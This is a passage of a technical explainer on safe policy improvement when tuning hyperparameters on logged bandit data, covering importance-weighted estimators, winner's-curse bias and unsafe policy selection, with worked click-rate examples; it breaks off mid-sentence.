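# Safe policy improvement when tuning hyperparameters on logged bandit data

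## The data, the estimates and the promise not to do worse

Off-policy learning trains a decision rule on records of decisions that another rule made. Search engines, shops, news sites and hospitals routinely collect such records, which include the information available at each decision, the action taken and the outcome. Engineers can train a new rule on these records alone, without trying unproven rules on live users or patients. Safe policy improvement allows the new rule to replace the old one only if the chance that it performs worse is below a limit the engineers set in advance.

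The condition matters a great deal when engineers tune hyperparameters, the settings that a training procedure does not learn. They train a rule under each of many settings, score every rule on logged data and keep the one with the best score. *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (Saito and Nomura, 2024) showed in simulations that the rule chosen this way can perform worse than the one already running, even when the estimated gain is large.

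### Logged bandit data

A news site might have several headlines for the same article. When a reader arrives, the site has some information about the visit, such as the device and the time of day, which is the context x. The site shows one headline, the action a, and records the reward r, which is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. A file of such triples (x, a, r) is called logged bandit data. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler at a row of them learns the payout of only the machine just played. Likewise, the data don't show whether the same reader would have clicked on a different headline.

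The obvious shortcut of fitting a model to predict clicks, then always showing the headline with the highest prediction, can fail. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) explain why in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*. Suppose one action occurs a million times in the log and another a hundred times. A learning algorithm that must trade off accuracy between the two will fit the common action well and the rare one badly. The resulting rule may then choose the rare action because its poorly fitted prediction happens to be the highest.

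A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of each action in each context. The logging policy, π0, is the policy that produced the log. Here it is also the baseline, the policy already running that a new one must not perform worse than. The propensity of a round is the probability with which π0 chose the logged action. The value of a policy, V(π), is the expected reward per round if the site deployed it. For the news site, this is the average click probability per visit, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes as one of the main business metrics of a web portal.

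All this assumes that readers arrive independently from one unchanging population and that today's headline does not affect tomorrow's context. The second assumption often fails in medicine, because a treatment changes the patient's later state. The first fails to some degree almost everywhere. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) say that their probabilistic guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes over time, and note that advertisers commonly retrain their policies daily for this reason.

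### Estimating the value of a policy that has never run

An off-policy estimator uses data from one policy to estimate the value of another. The usual starting point is the importance weight, the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the propensity:

w = π(a|x) / π0(a|x)

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) is the average of weight times reward over the n rounds of the log:

IPS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

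If the new policy would choose an action three times as often as π0 did, that action gets a weight of 3, so each click on it counts three times.

Suppose there are two headlines, A and B. On phones the logging policy shows A with probability 0.8, and on desktops it shows each with probability 0.5. The new policy would show A with probability 0.4 on phones and 0.9 on desktops. The log has five rounds.

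| Round | Context | Headline | Click r | Propensity | New policy's probability | Weight w | w × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phone | A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | phone | B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | desktop | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | desktop | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | phone | B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The last column sums to 5.3, so the IPS estimate is 5.3/5 = 1.06. The arithmetic is correct, even though a click rate cannot exceed 1. More than half of the total comes from the single click in round 5.

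What speaks for IPS is that it is correct on average. Write μ(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x. For a fixed context,

E[w r | x] = Σₐ π0(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π0(a|x)] · μ(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) μ(x, a),

and averaging both sides over contexts gives E[w r] = V(π).

The proof needs full support, meaning that π0 must give positive probability to any action that π might take in the same context. If π0 never shows a headline that π favours, the terms for that headline are missing from the sum, and with non-negative rewards IPS is too low on average. Even with full support, how useful the estimate is in practice depends on overlap, the degree to which π0 tries the actions that π favours. The proof also assumes that π was fixed before anyone looked at these rounds. If someone picks π because it scored well on them, the equality no longer applies to that score.

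Ideally, the system records the propensities, the probabilities of its choices, as it makes them, which Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging". Where nobody recorded them, Strehl and colleagues estimate them by regression, and they allow for a logging policy with no deliberate randomness. If a site always showed headline A on Monday and B on Tuesday, to equally many readers from the same population, its log looks on average like one from a site that tossed a coin. This works only to the extent that Monday's readers resemble Tuesday's.

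An estimator that is right on average can still be far off on a single dataset if its variance is high. The variance of IPS is (E[w²r²] − V(π)²)/n. Clicks are 0 or 1, so r² equals r and the first term is the mean of w²r. This term grows quickly when π favours actions that π0 rarely took.

Self-normalised IPS reduces the scatter by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

SNIPS(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

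Under full support the weights have an expected value of 1, so their sum should be close to n. In the five-round log they sum to 8.5 instead of 5, which suggests that the log happens to contain too many heavily weighted rounds. Dividing the weighted sum of rewards by 8.5 gives 0.62. This estimate is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it always lies within their range. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, proposed this estimator for learning from logged bandit data after identifying what they call a severe problem with the one in common use. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias. Thomas and colleagues, who use the same idea to rank policies, describe it as a lower-variance but biased alternative to ordinary importance sampling.

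The doubly robust estimator (DR) brings back the click model, in a safer role. Let m(x, a) be a model's prediction of the reward, and m(x, π) = Σₐ π(a|x) m(x, a) its prediction for the new policy in context x. Then

DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ m(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (rᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first term alone is called the direct method, and it is only as accurate as the model. The second term corrects the prediction with the model's observed errors, weighted as in IPS. Suppose a model predicts click rates of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B on phones, and 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B on desktops. The direct method then gives 0.504 for the five rounds, the weighted errors add 0.108, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.612.

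The name refers to the fact that the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is accurate, a property Dudík and colleagues analyse in detail. The correction removes any bias in the model if the propensities are correct, and if the model is correct, its errors average to zero whatever the weights are. Their analysis requires the model to be independent of the rounds used for the estimate, which is simple to arrange by fitting the model on a separate part of the log. Large weights are still a problem. In the example, the correction from round 2 alone is −1.8, because the model predicted a click with probability 0.6 and the reader did not click.

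### What engineers tune, and on which rounds

A candidate is the policy that training produces under one hyperparameter setting. In their experiments, for example, Saito and Nomura first fit a model of the reward, m, and then turn it into a policy with the softmax rule, under which π(a|x) is proportional to exp(β · m(x, a)). The list below gives the choices their search covers, followed by one that many practitioners would add.

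- **Model class.** The reward model is either a logistic regression or a random forest.
- **Regularisation.** This limits how closely the model follows the training data. For logistic regression the search varies the penalty parameter from 0.001 to 1,000, and for the forest it varies, among other things, the maximum depth of the trees from 2 to 32.
- **Softmax temperature.** The parameter β, the inverse temperature, runs from 0.01 to 100.
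- **Clipping.** A threshold τ keeps very small propensities from producing very large weights.

The temperature β controls how strongly a candidate policy favours the actions with the highest predicted reward. If the model predicts click rates of 0.06 and 0.05 for two headlines, the policy chooses the first with a probability of barely more than one half at β = 1, 73 per cent at β = 100 and above 99 per cent at β = 500. A sharper policy makes fuller use of the model's predictions, but it also tends to produce larger weights where it gives high probability to actions that π0 seldom took.

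Clipping replaces any propensity below τ with τ in the denominator of the weight. With τ = 0.5, the two weights of 3 in the example shrink to 1.2, and the IPS estimate falls from 1.06 to 0.70. Strehl and colleagues prove that, with correct propensities and non-negative rewards, the clipped estimate does not exceed the true value on average, but it can be far lower when the new policy favours actions that the logging policy rarely took. In a training objective, τ is a hyperparameter like any other. If τ also varies between candidates in the formula that scores them, the scores no longer measure the same quantity.

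Engineers split the log into training, validation and test rounds. They fit the candidates on the training rounds and compare them on the validation rounds, where each candidate's off-policy estimate is its validation score. They leave the test rounds untouched until the search is over, then use them to check the chosen policy. Saito and Nomura's simulations use 1,000 training and 1,000 validation rounds. They need no test rounds because Saito and Nomura can compute the chosen policy's true value in a simulation, which is not possible with a real log.

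How much data to set aside for the safety test is a matter of judgement. Thomas and colleagues use one fifth of the data for learning and searching and keep four fifths for the test, as do Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) in *CSPI-MT*. The test set is larger than is usual in supervised learning because a small improvement can only be distinguished from noise if the final estimate is precise. This leaves little data for the search, and Cho and colleagues call a choice based on so small a fraction highly unstable.

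### What the guarantee says

Let π̂ be the policy that is in operation at the end of the whole procedure, whether a new one or the old one. The procedure is safe at level δ if

P( V(π̂) < V(π0) ) ≤ δ

The guarantee is that the probability of deploying a policy with a lower value than the logging policy is at most δ, for instance 5 per cent. The policies' values are fixed but unknown, so this probability comes from the random sampling of the log and any randomness in the procedure. In practice the guarantee relies on a lower confidence bound on the improvement, a number computed so that it lies below the true improvement with a stated probability.

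The guarantee limits how often the procedure replaces π0 with a worse policy, but with δ = 0.05 this does not make a policy that passes 95 per cent certain to be good. Suppose 100 teams, each with its own log, follow the procedure. On average, at most five of them end up with a worse policy. But every team that keeps π0 counts as a success, so if only eight teams deploy a new policy, five of those eight policies may be worse than π0.

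Published guarantees differ in what they compare the new policy with. In Thomas and colleagues' original version, the user sets a target value, and the probability of returning a policy whose value is below the target is at most δ. If no policy qualifies, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". A fixed target makes sense when it is set externally, for example by a contract. More often the target is an estimate of the current policy's value, and Cho and colleagues object in *CSPI-MT* that the original method does not account for the error in that estimate. If the site's true click rate is 0.050 but a sample suggests 0.048, a policy worth 0.049 can meet the target and still be worse than the current policy. Their definition therefore compares V(π̂) with V(π0) directly, as does the formula above.

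A finite-sample guarantee holds for a log of any size, while an asymptotic one holds in the limit as the log grows. Under an asymptotic guarantee, the true error rate at any given size may be somewhat above δ. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) define both in *SNPL* and build an algorithm for each. Thomas and colleagues make a similar distinction between "safe" algorithms and "semi-safe" ones, which rest on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that an average of weighted rewards is normally distributed.

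There is a strong practical reason to accept the weaker guarantee, which holds only when the log is large enough. Finite-sample bounds have to cover the worst case and are often so cautious that no policy passes. In the *CSPI-MT* experiments, on two synthetic data sets and one from a French job-counselling trial, a finite-sample method found no improvement, although at least half of the candidate policies were better than the baseline. How large the log must be depends on the weights, and 20,000 rounds can be too few if a handful of them account for most of the estimate.

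A third difference is how much loss the guarantee tolerates. The formula above tolerates none, but *SNPL*, by Cho and colleagues, allows a proportional loss. The requirement becomes V(π̂) ≥ (1 − ε) V(π0), where the user picks the tolerance ε. The paper's motivating case is a company that wants to improve one outcome while protecting others, for example raising user retention with text messages without a large rise in delivery costs. Each protected outcome has its own tolerance, and all the requirements must hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. With a single outcome and ε = 0, this is the strict definition again. The tolerance should be small compared with the differences that matter. At a baseline of 0.050, for example, a tolerance of 10 per cent allows any policy worth 0.045 or more.

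None of these versions protects individuals. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that benefits 60 per cent of a group and harms the other 40 per cent by the same amount. The average rises, so a rule based only on averages would treat everyone. Their guarantee instead limits the probability that a person ends up worse off than without treatment. Protecting the average is reasonable for headlines but may not be for drugs, where a policy that is safe in the sense used here could still be unacceptable.

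### Why safety alone is not enough

Always keeping π0 trivially satisfies the guarantee, because V(π0) is never below itself and so the error rate is zero. Jin and Egami note a similar trivial solution in their setting, where treating people at random with a small enough probability meets the harm limit. A method for safe improvement must therefore also be judged on how often it finds a better policy when one exists.

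In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) allow an algorithm to abstain, and call it valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it either abstains or gives a correct answer. They ask separately how much data it needs before it stops abstaining. They find that improving on a baseline policy takes less data than finding the best policy, which is encouraging for anyone tuning one. When two actions have nearly the same effect, it takes a great many observations to tell which is better, but a policy that only has to improve on the baseline can choose the wrong one in those cases and still do almost as well.

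*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports three measures in its experiments: the mistake rate, which is the share of runs that return a policy worse than the baseline; the improvement rate, which is the share that return a strictly better one; and the average gain in value. The *CSPI-MT* paper also uses a calibration error, the distance between the actual error rate and the permitted rate δ. A method that never changes anything has an error rate of zero, and so a calibration error of δ. But when every candidate beats the baseline, no method can make a mistake, so every method has that same calibration error. The measure is informative mainly in the hard case where no candidate is an improvement and every deployment is a mistake.

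### The running example

The news site has trained 101 candidates and has 20,000 logged rounds that it didn't use to train any of them. Rewards are clicks, and the logging policy has a true value of 0.050, or one click in twenty visits. One candidate stays near the logging policy and improves on it, with a true value of 0.053. The other hundred move far from it and are worse, at 0.045 each, so choosing any of them would be an unsafe selection.

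| | Logging policy | Near candidate | Each of 100 far candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Mean of w²r | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.2475 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| Standard error of IPS | 0.0015 | 0.0018 | 0.0035 |

The last row follows from the variance formula. Its value is √((0.070 − 0.053²)/20,000) ≈ 0.0018 for the near candidate and √((0.2475 − 0.045²)/20,000) ≈ 0.0035 for a far one. The logging policy has a weight of 1 in every round, so its IPS estimate is the click rate in the log.

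The far candidates' scores are thus about twice as noisy as the near candidate's, because their clicks can have much larger weights. The mean of w²r divided by the true value is the average weight on the clicks that a candidate would collect if the site deployed it. This average is 1.3 for the near candidate and 5.5 for a far one. At the extreme, one click with a weight of 100 adds 100/20,000 = 0.005 to a far candidate's score, which equals the whole difference between its true value and the logging policy's. A click can add at most 0.00015 to the near candidate's score.

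## How choosing the best validation score goes wrong

Saito and Nomura write the usual tuning procedure as an algorithm. The search starts with the logging policy as its current best, which looks like a safeguard.

1. Make π0 the current best policy.
2. Let a search method propose a hyperparameter setting θ. The method may take into account the scores of all earlier settings.
3. Train a candidate with this setting on the training rounds.
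4. Compute the candidate's IPS estimate on the validation rounds. If it is higher than the current best policy's, the candidate becomes the current best.
5. Store the setting and its score, and return to step 2 until T trials are complete.

Starting from π0 gives little protection against returning a worse policy. The procedure returns the policy with the highest of T + 1 scores, only one of which belongs to π0. Even if all T candidates are worse than π0, one of them will replace it if it scores higher by chance.

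### Why the winning score is too high

An IPS estimate is no longer correct on average once someone picks the policy for its high score, and Saito and Nomura's Proposition 3.1 gives the direction of the error. Hold the training rounds fixed, so that each setting θ produces one definite policy. Write V(θ) for that policy's true value and V̂(θ) for its validation score. Let θ* be the setting with the highest true value and θ̂ the setting with the highest score. If the scores are unbiased, then

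E[V̂(θ̂)] ≥ V(θ*) ≥ E[V(θ̂)]

The left-hand inequality holds because θ̂ has the highest score in every log, so V̂(θ̂) ≥ V̂(θ*), and this remains true after averaging over logs. Since θ* does not depend on the validation rounds, the average of V̂(θ*) is V(θ*). The right-hand inequality holds because no setting has a higher true value than θ*, whichever one the search picks.

The difference between the two ends is the optimistic bias, the average amount by which the selected candidate's score exceeds its true value. In other fields it is called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. For randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) divides this bias into two parts. The first is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. The second, the regret, is the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen option. In the proposition, V(θ*)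 separates the two parts.

Choosing the highest validation score can overstate the chosen candidate's value without leading to a worse choice. Suppose two candidates are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with the same standard error. The higher score exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard errors on average, but the site loses nothing by choosing it. If one candidate is far better, it usually scores higher even without a favorable error, so the expected overestimate is smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, confirm in simulations that the expected overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart.

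The proposition assumes that the search finds the highest score in a set of settings fixed in advance. A search with a limited number of trials may never try θ*, in which case the best score it finds may be below V(θ*) on average.

How large can the excess be? Saito and Nomura's Proposition D.1 gives an upper limit for a finite set of K settings, provided that each round contributes a term between 0 and 1 to the score. With probability at least 1 − δ,

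V̂(θ̂) − V(θ*) ≤ √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) )

If the winning score exceeds V(θ*) by ε, it exceeds the winner's true value by at least ε, since that value is no higher than V(θ*). At least one of the K settings must then be overestimated by ε or more. For any one setting, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such an error to exp(−2nε²). Summing this limit over all K settings, setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. The bound covers every setting, so it also holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores.

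The limit grows very slowly with the number of settings and halves when the log becomes four times as long. For the news site's 101 candidates and 20,000 rounds, with δ = 0.05, it is 0.0138, more than a quarter of the site's click rate. This figure is too low, because the weighted reward of a far candidate can reach 100 in a single round. Rescaling the terms to lie between 0 and 1 multiplies the limit by 100, which makes it useless for a click rate. Saito and Nomura note that Chebyshev's inequality gives a weaker result without assuming bounded terms. For the news site, that limit is about 0.16, three times the click rate.

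### Why a better search does not solve the problem

Engineers normally judge a search method by how high a score it reaches. Proposition 3.2 separates this from what they want, a high true value. Write τ(θ) = V̂(θ) − V(θ) for the error in a setting's score, and θ_T for the setting that the search returns after T trials. The loss in true value compared with the best setting is

V(θ*) − V(θ_T) = [V̂(θ*) − τ(θ*)] − [V̂(θ_T) − τ(θ_T)]

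Adding and subtracting the highest available score, V̂(θ̂), and regrouping gives

V(θ*) − V(θ_T) = [V̂(θ̂) − V̂(θ_T)] + [τ(θ_T) − τ(θ*)] + [V̂(θ*) − V̂(θ̂)]

The first bracket is the validation regret, the gap between the highest available score and the score the search reached. More trials or a better search method can reduce it to zero. The last bracket is never positive, and the search doesn't affect it. The problem comes from the middle bracket, which measures how much more the validation score overestimates the chosen setting than the best one.

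In one possible log, the news site's near candidate scores exactly its true value, 0.053, but a far candidate wins with 0.0538. The first bracket is zero because the search has found the highest score. The middle one is 0.0088, because the far candidate scores 0.0538 but its true value is only 0.045. The last one is −0.0008. The total is 0.008, which is the difference between the two candidates' true values, 0.053 and 0.045.

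Saito and Nomura conclude that a search method does badly when it tries many overestimated settings and the errors have a heavy upper tail. This reading of the formula is plausible, but the formula is an identity that holds for any search on any log, so experiments are needed to show whether a stronger method gains more in the first bracket than it loses in the middle one.

### How the winner ends up below the logging policy

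Neither proposition implies that the chosen policy is worse than π0. If every candidate beats π0, any choice is an improvement, however optimistic the scores are. Selection is unsafe only if some candidates are worse than π0 and their scores have errors large enough to hide this. Unsafe selection becomes common when the bad candidates have noisier scores than the good ones. Off-policy estimates tend to have this problem, because the weights grow as a policy moves away from π0, and there is no reason to expect policies far from π0 to be good.

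For the news site, if the errors in the candidates' scores are normal and independent, the largest error among the hundred far candidates is on average 2.51 standard errors above zero. The highest-scoring far candidate therefore scores about 0.045 + 2.51 × 0.0035 = 0.0538 on average. This is more than the near candidate's average of 0.053, and the far candidate wins roughly six times in ten. The result depends heavily on how many far candidates the site tries.

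| Far candidates in the search | Average of their highest score | Chance that it beats the near candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0450 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.0504 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.0538 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.0564 | 94% |

A single far candidate does almost no harm, but with a thousand of them the site nearly always picks a bad policy, even though none is worse than the first.

Including π0 in the search hardly changes this, because it has the highest score in only one or two logs in a hundred. With a hundred far candidates in the search, the winner has an average score of 0.0544 but an average true value of 0.048. The site would expect a 9 per cent gain over π0 but would lose 4 per cent on average. The optimistic bias is 0.0064, of which 0.0014 is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the best candidate's value and 0.0050 is regret. If training had not produced the near candidate,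 a far candidate would replace π0 in about 97 logs out of 100.

Most of the damage comes from the far candidates' scores being noisier than the near candidate's. If all the scores were equally noisy, at the near candidate's level, the best of the hundred would average 0.0496 and beat the near candidate in about one log in twenty. A longer log also helps, because it shrinks the errors without changing the true differences. With 80,000 rounds instead of 20,000, both standard errors halve, and a far candidate beats the near one in about one log in 400.

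Assuming independent errors is too pessimistic here, since the site scores all candidates on the same rounds. Two policies that favour the same headlines give large weights to the same clicks, so their errors are positively correlated. If every pair of far candidates has a correlation of 0.5, their highest score averages 0.0512 instead of 0.0538, and it exceeds the near candidate's score about 30 per cent of the time. With perfect correlation, the hundred candidates behave like one, and the chance falls back to 2 per cent. Any error that far and near candidates share, such as one caused by unusually many clicks in the log, cancels when the site compares them.

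Correlation also makes a bad result harder to recognise. When a few lucky clicks raise the estimate for one far candidate, they also raise the estimates for similar policies. These policies then fill the top of the ranking, and their agreement looks like confirmation. The example probably understates the problem because it assumes normal errors. Estimates with a few very large weights usually have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution, and choosing the highest score favours estimates from that tail.

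### The failure in simulation

Saito and Nomura tested the usual procedure in a simulated environment. Each context is a list of ten random numbers, and there are ten actions. A formula with randomly drawn parameters gives the probability of a reward for each context and action. The logging policy is a softmax of these true probabilities, with a temperature parameter β0 that works like the candidates' β. At β0 = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and at β0 = 20 it nearly always chooses one of the best actions. The candidates instead estimate the reward probabilities from 1,000 training rounds. The search runs for 1,000 trials and scores the candidates on another 1,000 rounds. The results are averages over 25 random seeds.

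Their main search method is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a popular adaptive method that uses earlier scores to propose settings likely to score well. TPE steadily raised the validation score at all three temperatures, but the true value also rose only when the logging policy was poor.

| β0 | V(π0) | V(π0) as a share of the best possible value | Largest possible gain over π0 | True value after the search |
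|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.501 | 0.67 | 49% | Much better than π0 |
| 3 | 0.580 | 0.78 (see below) | 28% | About the same as π0 |
| 20 | 0.719 | 0.97 | 3.5% | Well below π0 |

The shares come from a table in Saito and Nomura's appendix, except that this report uses 0.78 for β0 = 3 instead of the printed 0.831. In every other column, dividing the value by its share gives a best possible value of about 0.744. The best possible value depends on the environment, not the logging policy, so it should be the same for β0 = 3, which makes the share 0.580/0.744, or 0.78. The printed figure is probably an error, but it doesn't affect the conclusions.

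At β0 = 3, the search greatly improved the score but barely improved the true value. The average true value ended slightly above that of π0, but individual runs could still end below it. Saito and Nomura call tuning in this setting a waste of time and resources. At β0 = 20, the chosen policy was significantly worse than π0, but engineers with a real log would see only the scores, which indicated a substantial improvement.

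β0 = 20 is, unsurprisingly, the worst case. π0 leaves almost no room for improvement, and it is built on the true rewards while the candidates are built on estimates, so most candidates are worse than π0. Their scores are also very noisy. If one action has an expected reward 0.3 higher than another, the logging policy chooses it about 400 times as often at β0 = 20, but only 2.5 times as often at β0 = 3. A candidate that favours the second action therefore gets enormous weights whenever that action appears in the log. A production system that engineers have improved for years is probably closer to this case than to random choice.

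Replacing IPS with the doubly robust estimator gave similar results, so the failure isn't specific to the simplest estimator. Random search, which draws settings without regard to earlier scores, showed the same failure. It reached lower validation scores than TPE, but its true values were about equal to TPE's at β0 = 0 and 3, and better at β0 = 20. To explain this, Saito and Nomura compared the errors of the settings each method tried and found that TPE sampled large overestimates more often. This supports their account of the middle bracket, but the comparison is for β0 = 3, where the two methods' true values were about equal, and not for β0 = 20, where random search did better.

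Adaptive search is often harmless, at least in supervised learning, where every validation example shows the correct answer. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies, leaving out the 38.5 per cent in which tuning brought hardly any true improvement at any point. In about 60 per cent of the remaining runs, the search never moved from a better setting to a worse one that had a higher validation score. In about 10 per cent, it ended with a worse model than it started with. Longer searches made the problem more likely, though with diminishing effect, and larger datasets made it less likely.

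Their comparison of search methods had a different result from the one at β0 = 20. Two adaptive methods, HEBO and SMAC3, chose a setting worse than an earlier leader slightly more often than random search did, but the loss was considerably smaller when this happened. HEBO's chosen setting was also significantly closer to the best one it had tried. Schneider and colleagues suggest that such methods may smooth out some of the noise because they fit a model to the scores. The results probably differ because in supervised learning each example counts equally for every model, so the scores are about equally noisy across the search. Importance weights make some scores noisier than others, and an adaptive method can then be drawn towards the settings with the least reliable scores.

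### Preferring the worse of two policies

Having many candidates makes selection worse, but IPS can go wrong with only two. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2018), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection rule fair if it is at least as likely to return the best policy as any other policy. They show that choosing the policy with the higher IPS estimate can be unfair in this sense, even though both estimates are unbiased.

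In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.1 and another always gives 1. The logging policy takes the first action with probability 0.9 and the second otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.19. The new policy always takes the second, so its expected reward is 1. If the log has a single round, then with probability 0.9 it contains the first action, which the new policy never takes. IPS then estimates the new policy's value as 0 and the logging policy's as 0.1, so choosing the higher estimate selects the much worse policy nine times out of ten. If the logging policy takes the good action less often, the new policy's advantage grows, but the IPS estimate is less likely to reflect it. A longer log does not rule out this problem, because for any number of rounds it returns if the logging policy takes the good action rarely enough.

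Choosing the best validation score can go wrong because inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates can be skewed. An IPS estimate can be correct on average across logs but far too low on most of them, because it is huge on a few. Validation compares policies on only one log, where the estimate is likely to be far too low.

In this example the mistake is to keep π0, which is safe but wasteful. Skewness can also lead to an unsafe selection when π0 is the policy that depends on rare successes. Suppose π0 takes an action worth 0.1 in 99 per cent of rounds and an action worth 1 in the remaining 1 per cent. Its value is 0.109, while a candidate that always takes the common action has a value of 0.1. The rare action is absent from a log of 50 rounds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. In that case π0 scores 0.1 and the candidate, with weights of 1/0.99, scores 0.101. The usual procedure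 therefore replaces π0 with a worse policy in most logs, even with only one candidate and no large weights. The loss is small, but it is hard to detect from these logs because they contain no rounds with the better action.

Dividing by the sum of the weights does not reliably fix this. In the longer 2017 version of the paper, Doroudi and colleagues compare a short-sighted policy with a much better far-sighted one in a task with 200 successive decisions, using 1,000 logged sequences. The short-sighted policy got the higher IPS estimate about 60 per cent of the time and the higher self-normalised estimate about 95 per cent. This shows that reducing variance need not improve a ranking, but the figures do not carry over to bandit data, because each round's weight there is a single ratio and not a product of 200.

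### Propensity overfitting

IPS can also give a policy a high score because of how much weight the policy puts on the logged actions, regardless of how good those actions were. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. With click data, each clicked round adds its weight to the score, while a round without a click adds nothing, however large its weight. A policy that happens to put large weights on many logged rounds therefore gets a higher score from the clicked rounds without being penalized for the others.

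Consider a headline that π0 shows with probability 0.01 and that readers click with probability 0.3. A candidate that always shows this headline is worth 0.3. Each time the headline appears in the log, its weight is 1/0.01 = 100, so in a log of 50 rounds a single click on it adds 100/50 = 2 to the score. The probability of at least one such click is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.3)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.14

The candidate scores 2 or more in about 14 per cent of logs, although no reward can exceed 1, and exactly 0 in the rest. The average over all logs is 0.3, as it should be, but no single log gives an estimate near that.

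Now suppose π0 is worth 0.5. Its score is an ordinary average of clicks and can't exceed 1, so this one candidate replaces it in 14 per cent of logs. If the search includes twenty such candidates, each favouring a different headline with the same propensity and click probability, at least one scores 2 or more in about 95 per cent of logs. The site would almost always deploy a policy worth 0.3 instead of one worth 0.5.

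The average weight should be close to 1, so a value far from 1 is a warning. For the candidate with the rare headline, the average is 0, 2, 4 or another even number, depending on how often the headline appears in the log. Self-normalisation keeps the estimate from exceeding 1, but it doesn't add data. The headline is missing from 61 per cent of logs, which leaves the self-normalised estimate undefined, and in most of the others the estimate is based on one reader.

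Swaminathan and Joachims construct a more extreme case with k contexts and k actions, where the logging policy chooses uniformly. With their losses translated into rewards, a correct action earns 2 and any other action earns 1. If no context occurs twice in the log, a policy can repeat the logged action in every context it has seen. All its weights are then k, so its IPS score is at least k, although no policy is worth more than 2. Subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the value of all policies equally, yet it reverses which policies IPS favours. The rewards become 0 and −1, so a policy gets a perfect score of 0 by avoiding every logged action.

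Their experiments show the effect in training. They turned four multi-label classification datasets into bandit logs by letting a weak classifier choose the labels and recording only its errors. They then trained policies on the logs with an IPS-based method that already clips large weights and penalises variance. The learned policy's average weight was between 1.2 and 5.4 when they shifted the losses to be negative, which corresponds to positive rewards, and below 0.3 on all four datasets when they shifted the losses to be positive. With the self-normalised version of the method, the average weight stayed between 0.82 and 0.98 under either shift.

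The policies also differed greatly. On the TMC dataset, which has 22 possible labels, the IPS-based method with positive losses got an average of 17.3 labels wrong per item. Random guessing would get 11 wrong, and the logging policy got 3.4 wrong. The self-normalised version got 2.1 wrong under either shift.

This mechanism has less scope in hyperparameter search than in training. The candidates learn from separate rounds, so they can't simply copy the actions in the validation log. Any excess weight they put on those actions arises by chance, but a search over many settings then selects for it. Self-normalisation has become a standard remedy, although *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) claims that additive control variates are better.

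### Correcting the winner's score afterwards

Correcting the winner's inflated score, or estimating its value again on fresh rounds, makes the forecast less biased but doesn't improve the policy, because the policy has already been selected. Berman and colleagues point out that regret depends only on which option someone selects, not on its estimated value. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) likewise object in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that existing corrections can't help find a more effective policy if the learned one is ineffective.

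Suppose the news site has picked a far candidate with a score of 0.0544, and a perfect correction lowers this to 0.045. The site now sees that the policy is worse than π0 and keeps π0. This prevents a loss of 0.005, but the site still misses a gain of 0.003 from the near candidate, which it rejected. Not every correction is this accurate. Fresh rounds remove the exaggeration due to selection, but if the site estimates values with a reward model, the model's errors can also make policies look better than they are. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies this problem.

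Corrections can even make a decision harder. Berman and colleagues consider companies that test challengers against an existing default, as the news site does, but with a randomised experiment instead of a log. They warn that removing bias usually adds variance, possibly so much that the company can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile. In their simulations, uncorrected estimates were better for choosing between options whenever the options differed at all.

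That advice assumes that the outcomes of all options have the same variance. It does not apply to the news site, where a far candidate's score is twice as noisy as the near candidate's. Subtracting the same amount from every score would leave the ranking unchanged. To change the choice, the site has to subtract more from the noisier scores before it picks a winner. This adjustment is half of Saito and Nomura's remedy.

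## Choosing the estimator and the lower bound that score a candidate

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a margin wide enough to account for noise. Engineers have to choose formulas for both the estimate and the margin, and the choice can change whether a candidate passes. On the news site's 20,000 rounds, the near candidate passes under some formulas and fails under others.

### Estimating the improvement directly

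Safety depends on the improvement, V(π) − V(π0). Subtracting the average reward, which is the IPS estimate of V(π0), from the candidate's IPS estimate gives

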